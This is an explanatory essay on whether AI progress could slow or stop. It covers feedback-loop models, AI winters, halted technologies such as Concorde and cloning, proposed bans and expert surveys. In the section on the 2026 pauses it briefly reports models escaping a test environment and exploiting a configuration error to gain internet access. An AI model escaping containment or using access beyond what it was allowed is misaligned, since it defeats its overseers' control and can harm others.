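One experiment suggests that AI agents quickly run out of easy improvements. METR's researchers compared what people and agents achieved for the same money on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They estimated that human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in training speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' progress curve came from a single run on one heavily optimised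 task, so it is weak evidence about research that opens up a new approach.

If a bottleneck weakens the loop completely, research falls back to the path of constant effort, where progress slows but does not stop. A true halt requires something more. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which new methods work only at large scale:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100. Improving A further doesn't raise capability, because developers lack the computing power to use the better methods.

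This plateau is permanent only if training compute never grows again and nobody finds methods suited to smaller runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many large-scale methods because their computing power kept growing. If it stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for methods that make better use of what they have, as university researchers with small budgets already do.

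### Spurts and low ceilings

AI may also improve some parts of AI development much faster than others. Suppose training a model consists of two stages that each take 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If that stage becomes ten times as efficient, the total drops from 100 units to 55. However efficient it becomes, the total can't fall below 50, so overall efficiency can't more than double until someone improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves has little room for improvement, as is the case for the low-level programs on a chip.

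Burtsev models a ceiling on a whole approach to AI. Research becomes harder as capability x approaches a limit X, with

difficulty = 2 / (X − x)

Here difficulty means the rate at which further progress slows as capability, x, rises. Suppose the limit on capability, X, is 1 and the feedback from AI has a constant strength of 5. At the start, difficulty is 2, so the feedback is 2.5 times as strong as acceleration requires. When x reaches 0.6, difficulty has risen to 5, equal to the feedback. Beyond that point acceleration fades, although capability continues to rise slowly towards X. Burtsev stresses that X should not be read as a final ceiling, because a new AI design could raise it.

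AI might also improve much more at optimising algorithms, where a program can check the results, than at work that depends on judgement. Progress in algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, while progress in most economically useful abilities would not. Similarly, if there were a hard ceiling on capability, better algorithms would let AI reach it with less and less computing but could never raise it. Economic models can show what effects such a ceiling would have, but not whether one exists, because the modeller has to assume it.

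In a research note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say that none of the bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Six years to an explosion, or a loop that is far too weak

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research at once. Better software helps people design chips, better chips help software research, and the extra income pays for more of both. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields, growth becomes explosive and the model's output goes to infinity within six years.

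By contrast, the science-fiction writer and technology forecaster Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of other technologies, so he is not predicting a stall.

Much of the disagreement comes from how much of the research each side assumes AI is doing. Naam starts from data on AI's present contribution, while Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen after software research no longer needed people. Cunningham and colleagues' model, which Naam uses in his main chart, shows how much this matters. It estimates the gain in research effort per index point as

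γ × S

where γ is how much one more point is worth compared with running more copies of the AI, and S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older estimates put γ at 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies. Nobody outside the companies knows S.

| Share of research spending on AI researchers | Gain in research effort per point | Compared with the 15 percent threshold |
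|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5–3% | 5 to 10 times too weak |
| 50% | 7.5–15% | up to 2 times too weak |
| 100% | 15–30% | strong enough |

A share of 10 percent gives the same range as Naam's estimate. Both sides could therefore be right, because the loop could be far too weak today but become strong enough as AI takes over more of the work. Experiments could still limit it. In the 50 percent row, even if AI replaced every human researcher, half the budget would still go on computing for experiments, and the loop would at best just reach the threshold.

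Another difference is that Davidson and colleagues count feedback through chips and the economy. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, the strengths of the separate loops add up, and the total has to exceed 1. A software loop of 0.56 would then need more than 0.44 from the extra chips and data that AI's earnings pay for. These loops are slower because companies have to build factories and power plants. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the rough odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration alone at 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are the researchers' judgements.

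Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. In the 20-day project above, AI would also have to find ways to shorten the ten days of experiments. Whether it can is a question about research and engineering, and the answer is built into the equations as an assumption.

Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against that observation. It is weaker evidence against his view of the loop, which could have become stronger and still be too weak. The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that the answer matters much, and in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) he is sceptical that discussions of AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion. A loop that fades may also be enough for machines to surpass human experts, since steady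 progress can take them that far without an explosion.

### Thorstad's objections and the main reply

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that AI is unlikely to improve itself at an accelerating rate for long. He holds that predicting sustained acceleration is a strong claim that needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas get harder to find. A single slow step, such as an experiment, can hold back a whole process. Energy, materials and money are limited. Large increases in computing power have also often brought only modest performance gains, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

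None of these reasons for growth to slow implies that it would stop. The argument from chess also depends on how skill is measured, because a steady rise in Elo rating is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

The main reply is that the evidence for diminishing returns comes from fields where research effort grew only as fast as organisations could hire people and buy equipment. Chip makers, for example, kept up steady exponential growth by expanding their research 18-fold over four decades. If better AI expands the research effort, progress can still accelerate as ideas get harder to find, provided φ is larger than β. Thorstad's reasons make this harder to achieve, but only measuring φ and β can show whether it happens.

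A short period of acceleration can also have a large effect. In the table above, a loop with a φ of 1.5 raises the stock of ideas to 16 in three years, and research effort rises from 0.5 to 32 a year. If a bottleneck then stopped all further growth in effort, the AI researchers would still add 32 to the stock every year. A century after the start, the stock would be about 3,100, compared with 51 if AI had never helped.

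## Past and present halts in research and technology

In economic models of research, AI methods stop improving permanently only if research effort keeps shrinking towards zero. AI lost much of its funding twice, in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s, after the field disappointed its funders. Research effort fell during these periods, which are known as AI winters.

### The winter after the Lighthill report

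In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, to assess AI. In his report, published the next year, Lighthill approved of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but thought attempts to connect the two by building general-purpose robots had failed. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which every extra object or choice multiplies the possibilities a program has to search.

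The council withdrew most of its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Edinburgh had to end its work on Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. American funding fell because a 1969 law required the Defense Department to pay only for research with a direct military purpose, which made its research agency, DARPA, less willing to support open-ended work. In 1976 DARPA ended a five-year speech-recognition programme that had cost about $3 million a year, although one of its systems could recognise about 1,000 words.

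Research continued on a smaller scale. Groups in Marseille and Edinburgh developed Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. Carnegie Mellon and IBM worked on the statistical methods that commercial speech recognition later used. Stanford researchers built MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred if-then rules collected from specialists.

Programs of this kind, called expert systems, revived AI funding. Digital Equipment Corporation began using one in 1980 to check customers' computer orders, and reportedly saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Japan started a large national programme in 1982. In 1983, ten years after Lighthill's report, Britain followed with the £350 million Alvey programme, which had AI as one of its main subjects.

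### The collapse of the expert-systems market

Expert systems often gave poor answers in cases their rules did not cover, and the rules became harder to maintain as they multiplied. Many ran on Lisp machines, specialised computers that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same software for less, and the Lisp machine market, worth roughly half a billion dollars, collapsed. DARPA cut its AI spending sharply at about the same time, and Japan closed its programme in 1992 without reaching its main goals. By one count, more than 300 AI companies had shut down, gone bankrupt or been sold by the end of 1993.

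Capability still kept rising. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and banks later used its successors to read cheques. In 1992 an IBM program that had learned backgammon by playing against itself played nearly as well as the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, even though chess is a standard example of a combinatorial explosion.

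No single event ended the second winter, but the largest change came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an object-recognition contest by a wide margin. It had trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. AI research budgets had not paid for the photographs, which came from the internet, or for developing the cards.

In both winters, critics were largely right about the popular methods of the time, blind search and hand-written rules, which do have low ceilings. But researchers were already developing other methods, and computers kept getting cheaper because companies and households bought them for purposes other than AI.

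That second condition is weaker today. AI data centres are now among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so a collapse in AI spending would also reduce funding for developing better ones. It would, however, leave millions of chips that researchers could buy or rent cheaply. The two past recoveries show that a loss of funding need not be permanent, but they are too small a sample to establish that funding will always return.

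### A field that converges on one method

Neural networks could return in 2012 because a minority of researchers had kept working on them. A field in which nearly everyone pursues the same method might have no such minority. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025.

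They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and measured how unevenly each year's papers were spread across keywords. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. It stayed roughly flat until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By 2025 it had risen from 0.26 to 0.33. Over the same period, AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40 to over 55 percent. Researchers changed subfield 918,862 times during the whole study period, and 54 percent of those moves were into AI.

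Lu and colleagues then counted nouns as a stand-in for ideas. They treated a noun as established if it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. The number of active nouns rose after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and each time it later fell below the level at which the fitted curve flattens out. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. They conclude that bigger breakthroughs use up the variety of ideas that later breakthroughs would come from. They found a similar cycle in structural biology, after an advance in electron microscopy and after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

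The evidence that attention has narrowed is stronger than the evidence that ideas are running out. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that researchers can describe a new method in familiar words, and that a fashionable term can spread without any discovery behind it. The papers also leave out much unpublished company research, which matters more now that companies build the leading models.

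The curve is a weak basis for comparing cycles. It has six adjustable constants, and Lu and colleagues fitted it separately to each period. The AlexNet period, from 2012 to 2017, has only about six yearly values, so a curve with six constants could match them closely whatever the underlying pattern. The formula also allows for a decline at the end of each period but not for renewed growth. Lu and colleagues say the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion about language models.

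The study does not measure what AI systems can do. Capability rose quickly while attention narrowed, as one would expect if a field had found a productive method and concentrated on it. The study gives a reason why the next change of method might take longer to arrive once this one runs out. The delay would be permanent only if nobody ever returned to the neglected ideas, but old papers remain available and a small group can revive an idea.

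### Supersonic flight, nuclear power and cloning

AI's funding recovered within a decade or so of each winter. Some other technologies have stayed stopped for longer, for different reasons.

Supersonic passenger flight is physically possible but expensive, and it stopped mainly because of cost and law. Concorde burned about three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and its shock wave reached the ground as a loud boom. The US Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, partly because of public opposition to the noise, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. The ban ruled out many routes that might have paid for the aircraft, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for less than a year.

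Supersonic passenger flight has been halted worldwide since Concorde retired in 2003, though air forces have flown supersonic aircraft throughout. The halt may be ending. Boom, a US company, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, and that June the US president ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land.

Nuclear power stalled in some countries while others kept building reactors. In the United States, demand for electricity grew more slowly in the 1970s than utilities had expected, interest rates rose and construction ran over budget, so utilities began cancelling orders several years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The accident turned public opinion further against reactors and led to stricter rules. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and soon closed its last reactors. Germany closed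 its last three in 2023.

Meanwhile, France built enough reactors to supply about two thirds of its electricity, and China has connected more than 50 to its grid since 1991. The national halts still held down the world's nuclear output, which was only slightly higher in 2024 than in 2006. But the American halt has ended, with two new reactors starting up in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, and Italy's government has drafted a law to allow reactors again.

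Human reproductive cloning is the closest of the three to a complete worldwide halt. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep from an adult cell in 1996, and nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born since. The procedure is dangerous but probably biologically possible. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, but American researchers cloned human embryos to an early stage in 2013, and Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018.

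Law and public feeling have caused most of the halts. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, and the 2005 United Nations declaration against it is not binding. Cloning remains halted partly because few people want a clone, the risk to the child is obvious, and a country gains no wealth or military power by allowing it. A related ban failed when one scientist had more at stake. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite broad agreement among scientists that nobody should do this yet. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

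AI resembles nuclear power more than cloning. Governments expect economic and military benefits from it, and many people fear it. Like reactors, the largest data centres are expensive, easy to see and need local permission. If the resemblance holds, some countries might stop developing AI for decades while others continue.

### The pauses of 2026

The two leading American companies have recently slowed parts of their own work. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that the then-unreleased Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability OpenAI classes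 as critical.

OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the company's second pause in three months. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Five days later, OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts. The model that wrote them must have done most of its training before the pause, so a pause of this length may delay later models without causing a visible gap in results.

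In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry so that work on preventing risks could catch up with capability (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

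Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the run that starts in January can use methods that were not ready in November.

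Other measures would have larger effects. One is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable, with independent auditors checking how they use the rest. The table gives the estimates published by Lifland, Larsen and Dean.

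| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
| 15 percent cap from January 2027 | about a year until an intelligence explosion |

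A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays aren't longer because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their agreement with him is not independent support. All these figures assume that AI is close to taking over AI research, and if it isn't, waiting periods would matter less.

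These measures change when AI reaches a given level of capability, but they do not limit how capable it can eventually become. Their supporters do not want a permanent stall. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The signatories wrote that these tools did not yet exist.

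### Cancelled data centres

Residents have stopped some planned data centres. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026, and others have faced long delays. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and another $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents usually complain about electricity prices, water, noise and the loss of farmland.

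A developer who loses one site can often find another. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a proposed data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the data centre access to city water. The developer kept the site, just outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.

Local refusals to permit data centres raise costs and delay construction, but they would have to succeed nearly everywhere to halt it. Opponents could achieve more through national law, as they did with nuclear power in Italy. Even then, companies could build in other countries, and AI researchers could still use the data centres already in operation.

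### What a permanent ban would require

Some researchers want governments to enforce a halt. Lifland wants the United States to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks the world needs many years to learn how to build superintelligent AI safely, much longer than America's lead over China. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the United States stopped alone for longer than its lead, Chinese developers could overtake it, and the world's best AI would keep improving.

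The most detailed plan for a halt is a draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth the size of the largest runs so far. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

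Inspectors would start with some advantages. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and factories in Taiwan produce most of the world's advanced chips. A data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. Only a few countries would need to cooperate at first, as long as they included the ones that make the chips and the ones that own most of them.

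The number of people who must comply grows as training gets cheaper. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year, so a run of 10²⁶ operations keeps roughly 8,000 of them busy for a year. If methods for today's best models improved during a ban at the rate that Cunningham and colleagues give for GPT-2, 700-fold in seven years, then:

- After five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations, which the treaty would allow, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today.
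- After seven years, 11 chips could do it in a year, and the treaty would not require inspectors to monitor a group that small.
- After 14 years, a single chip could do it in six days.

Secretly matching today's best models would not yet end the stall, because capability would only have returned to its old level. But the same improvements would soon let someone surpass that level.

The ban would also slow those improvements, since large experiments would be illegal and most researchers would find other work. If methods improved at a tenth of the old rate, the five years would become 50 and the 14 years would become 140. If even the best possible methods needed more computing to reach a capability than anyone could hide, a ban on large runs could hold indefinitely. Otherwise, governments would also have to control ordinary computers or stop all research on algorithms. Stopping that research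 would be much harder than finding data centres, because a new algorithm can fit on a few pages.

Time is an even greater obstacle, because any constant risk of failure, however small, makes eventual failure certain. Suppose a ban has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, whether through a change of government, a war or a secret project. It has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years.

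A ban could last for ever only if its yearly risk of failure kept falling. For example, if the risk started at 1 percent and shrank by 1 percent of itself each year (to 0.99 percent, then 0.98 percent), the ban would have about a 37 percent chance of never failing. Better surveillance might reduce the risk in this way, and so might a world government with no rivals, which is close to the stable regime that Bostrom described. Cheaper training would raise the risk. Cloning has stayed banned for nearly thirty years with little surveillance, but few people have had a strong reason to break the ban.

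Neither Lifland nor Larsen and Dean propose anything like this. Lifland wants the halt to end when people know with high confidence how to build advanced AI safely. Larsen and Dean see their cap as a way to gain a year to agree on something more durable.

### Loss of industry in a catastrophe

A global catastrophe could stop AI research without anyone enforcing a ban. Chip-making depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, so a nuclear war or a very deadly pandemic could end production even if many engineers survived. Most chips already in use would fail within a decade or two.

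If people died out, the stall would probably be permanent, unless machines could maintain and improve themselves by then. If some survived, they would have to rebuild industry with oil and coal that are harder to reach than what their ancestors used. That could take centuries, but they would have books, scrap metal and the knowledge that computers are possible.

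## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

For more than fifty years, researchers have polled people in the field on when machines will match human intelligence. Few of these surveys let respondents answer "never", and even fewer distinguish a ceiling on a particular method from a hard ceiling on machine capability.

### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. AAAI (2025) collected answers from 475 people for its March report on the future of the field. Of these, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and about 20 percent were students. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Respondents could choose their topics, and only 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76 percent may be a share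 of fewer than 475 people.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the survey question as one about large language models. The question's wording covers every current approach, but it still concerns only the limits of current methods. Someone who expects a new design to reach human level next year and someone who thinks no machine ever will could both answer "very unlikely".

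Other answers suggest that many respondents expected a different method to work. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic (based on explicit logic and rules). According to the report's chapter on robots, there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to machines that act in the physical world at human level or beyond.

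It is also unclear what counts as scaling up. Developers have since made much of their progress with reinforcement learning, which some respondents may have considered a current approach and others a new one.

### Surveys that offered "never"

In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years since the workshop that founded AI. The organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 people who voted, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained these results from the organisers and published them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

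That 41 percent is the highest share of "never" answers in these surveys, and the wording probably contributed to it. "Every other aspect" could include emotions or consciousness, and a machine without them might still plan better than any person. On the same day, only 14 percent said people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a poll in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought the probability of such a machine existing would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, or ticked "never".

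| Probability that such a machine exists | Median year | Ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2040 | 4.1% |
| 90% | 2075 | 16.5% |

Someone who sees an 80 percent chance that such a machine will ever be built should tick "never" at 90 percent, so the one respondent in six in the last row did not necessarily think it impossible. Only the first row, which represents two people, comes close to measuring belief in a ceiling below human level.

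Even these answers were inconsistent. On an earlier question about which research approaches would help, 17.8 percent ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", about fifteen times the share that ticked "never" at the 10 percent level. Some may have misread the option. The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts, since 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence.

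Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence first existing. The median answer was 75 percent overall and 50 percent among the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI authors. Because the question set a deadline, respondents who gave low probabilities may have expected slow progress instead of a ceiling.

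Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their answers therefore exclude wars, bans and economic collapse, and don't measure how likely they thought it was that social causes would permanently stall AI research.

### Surveys of AI authors and the LEAP panel

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median for the automation of every occupation was 2116.

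Survey forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation are 69 years apart. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that could do every task could do every occupation too, so neither date deserves much weight.

The published curves also exclude the possibility of "never". *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a continuous probability distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions. The standard distribution eventually reaches 100 percent, so the results count a respondent who sees some chance of a permanent ceiling as expecting a late arrival. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, warns that leaving out a "never" option may make forecasts earlier, but it found no significant difference when it asked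 for a probability by a fixed date.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its eighth round, from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all the non-physical work of every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median forecast for the year this would happen, assuming it does, was 2050.

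Besides a hard ceiling, the other 20 percent includes arrival after 2100, a lasting ban, a catastrophe, systems that work but cost too much, and a panel that cannot agree on what it sees. The median expert therefore gives a hard ceiling below this level less than a 20 percent chance, perhaps far less.

### How recent forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. The table lists some of the largest errors.

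| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the mathematics test FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
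| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI authors, December 2024) | Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations solved in September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By late 2025 experts had become more optimistic that AI would help solve them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040.

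These misses are not independent, because a single surprise can make dozens of forecasts wrong in the same direction. Todd attributes many of his own misses to one uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. Both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard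 at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

Some forecasters predicted faster AI progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to roughly 75 percent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions, including Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than most.

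The direction of error has also changed over time. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

### Claims that AI could not do something or would soon stall

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would need general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion 18 years later.

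In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be hard to automate. They wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows. They were right that the rules were hard to discover, much as Dreyfus had been about other skills. But developers trained neural networks on examples instead, and in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

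In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that a model trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves a phone lying on it, because no text explains this. He said this would be true even of a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, language models could answer such questions correctly.

Two months later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. Marcus argued that larger networks were not gaining real comprehension, that scaling might already be close to diminishing returns, and that reliable AI would have to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. The essay gave no date or test score by which to judge its claims. If the title meant that systems based on deep learning would soon stop improving, it was wrong. GPT-4 followed a year later, and such systems now prove famous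 conjectures. The complaint about reliability has held up better, since the best models still get some simple visual questions wrong. Many of the mathematical results also rely on Lean, a symbolic checker, though neural networks find the proofs.

A more specific forecast by Marcus failed outright. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would advance rapidly in mathematics, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few who foresaw what happened in 2026.

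Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI's measurements of pretraining loss later supported this, but capability kept rising through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. His remark was correct for pretraining at the time, but it did not mean that AI would stall.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

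The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) collects errors in the other direction, many of them by founders of the field.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a person can | 1985 |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent" machine will probably exist | 2000 |
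| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1978 |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities | About 2010 |

All five deadlines passed without the predicted machine. Minsky later disputed the 1970 quotation, which came from a magazine article. Simon and Newell's chess prediction came true 29 years after their deadline, so they were wrong only about the date.

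Headlines and memorable quotations from famous optimists are a poor guide to what most researchers believed. In about 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. None chose five years, 1 percent chose ten, and a quarter chose more than 50.

### How much a poor record should count

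Lists of failed "never" claims make such claims look less reliable than they are. A prediction with a deadline can be checked when the deadline passes, but a claim that a machine will never do something can only be refuted or remain open, unless someone proves it. A list of settled claims will therefore contain almost nothing but failures, even if most "never" claims are true. A fair test would collect every such claim from, say, 1990 and count how many still stand.

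Repeated warnings of a stall have a similar problem. If AI had a 10 percent chance of stalling each year, someone who predicted a stall every year would be wrong nine times on average before being right. A run of false alarms is some evidence that the yearly chance is low, but it cannot show that the chance is zero.

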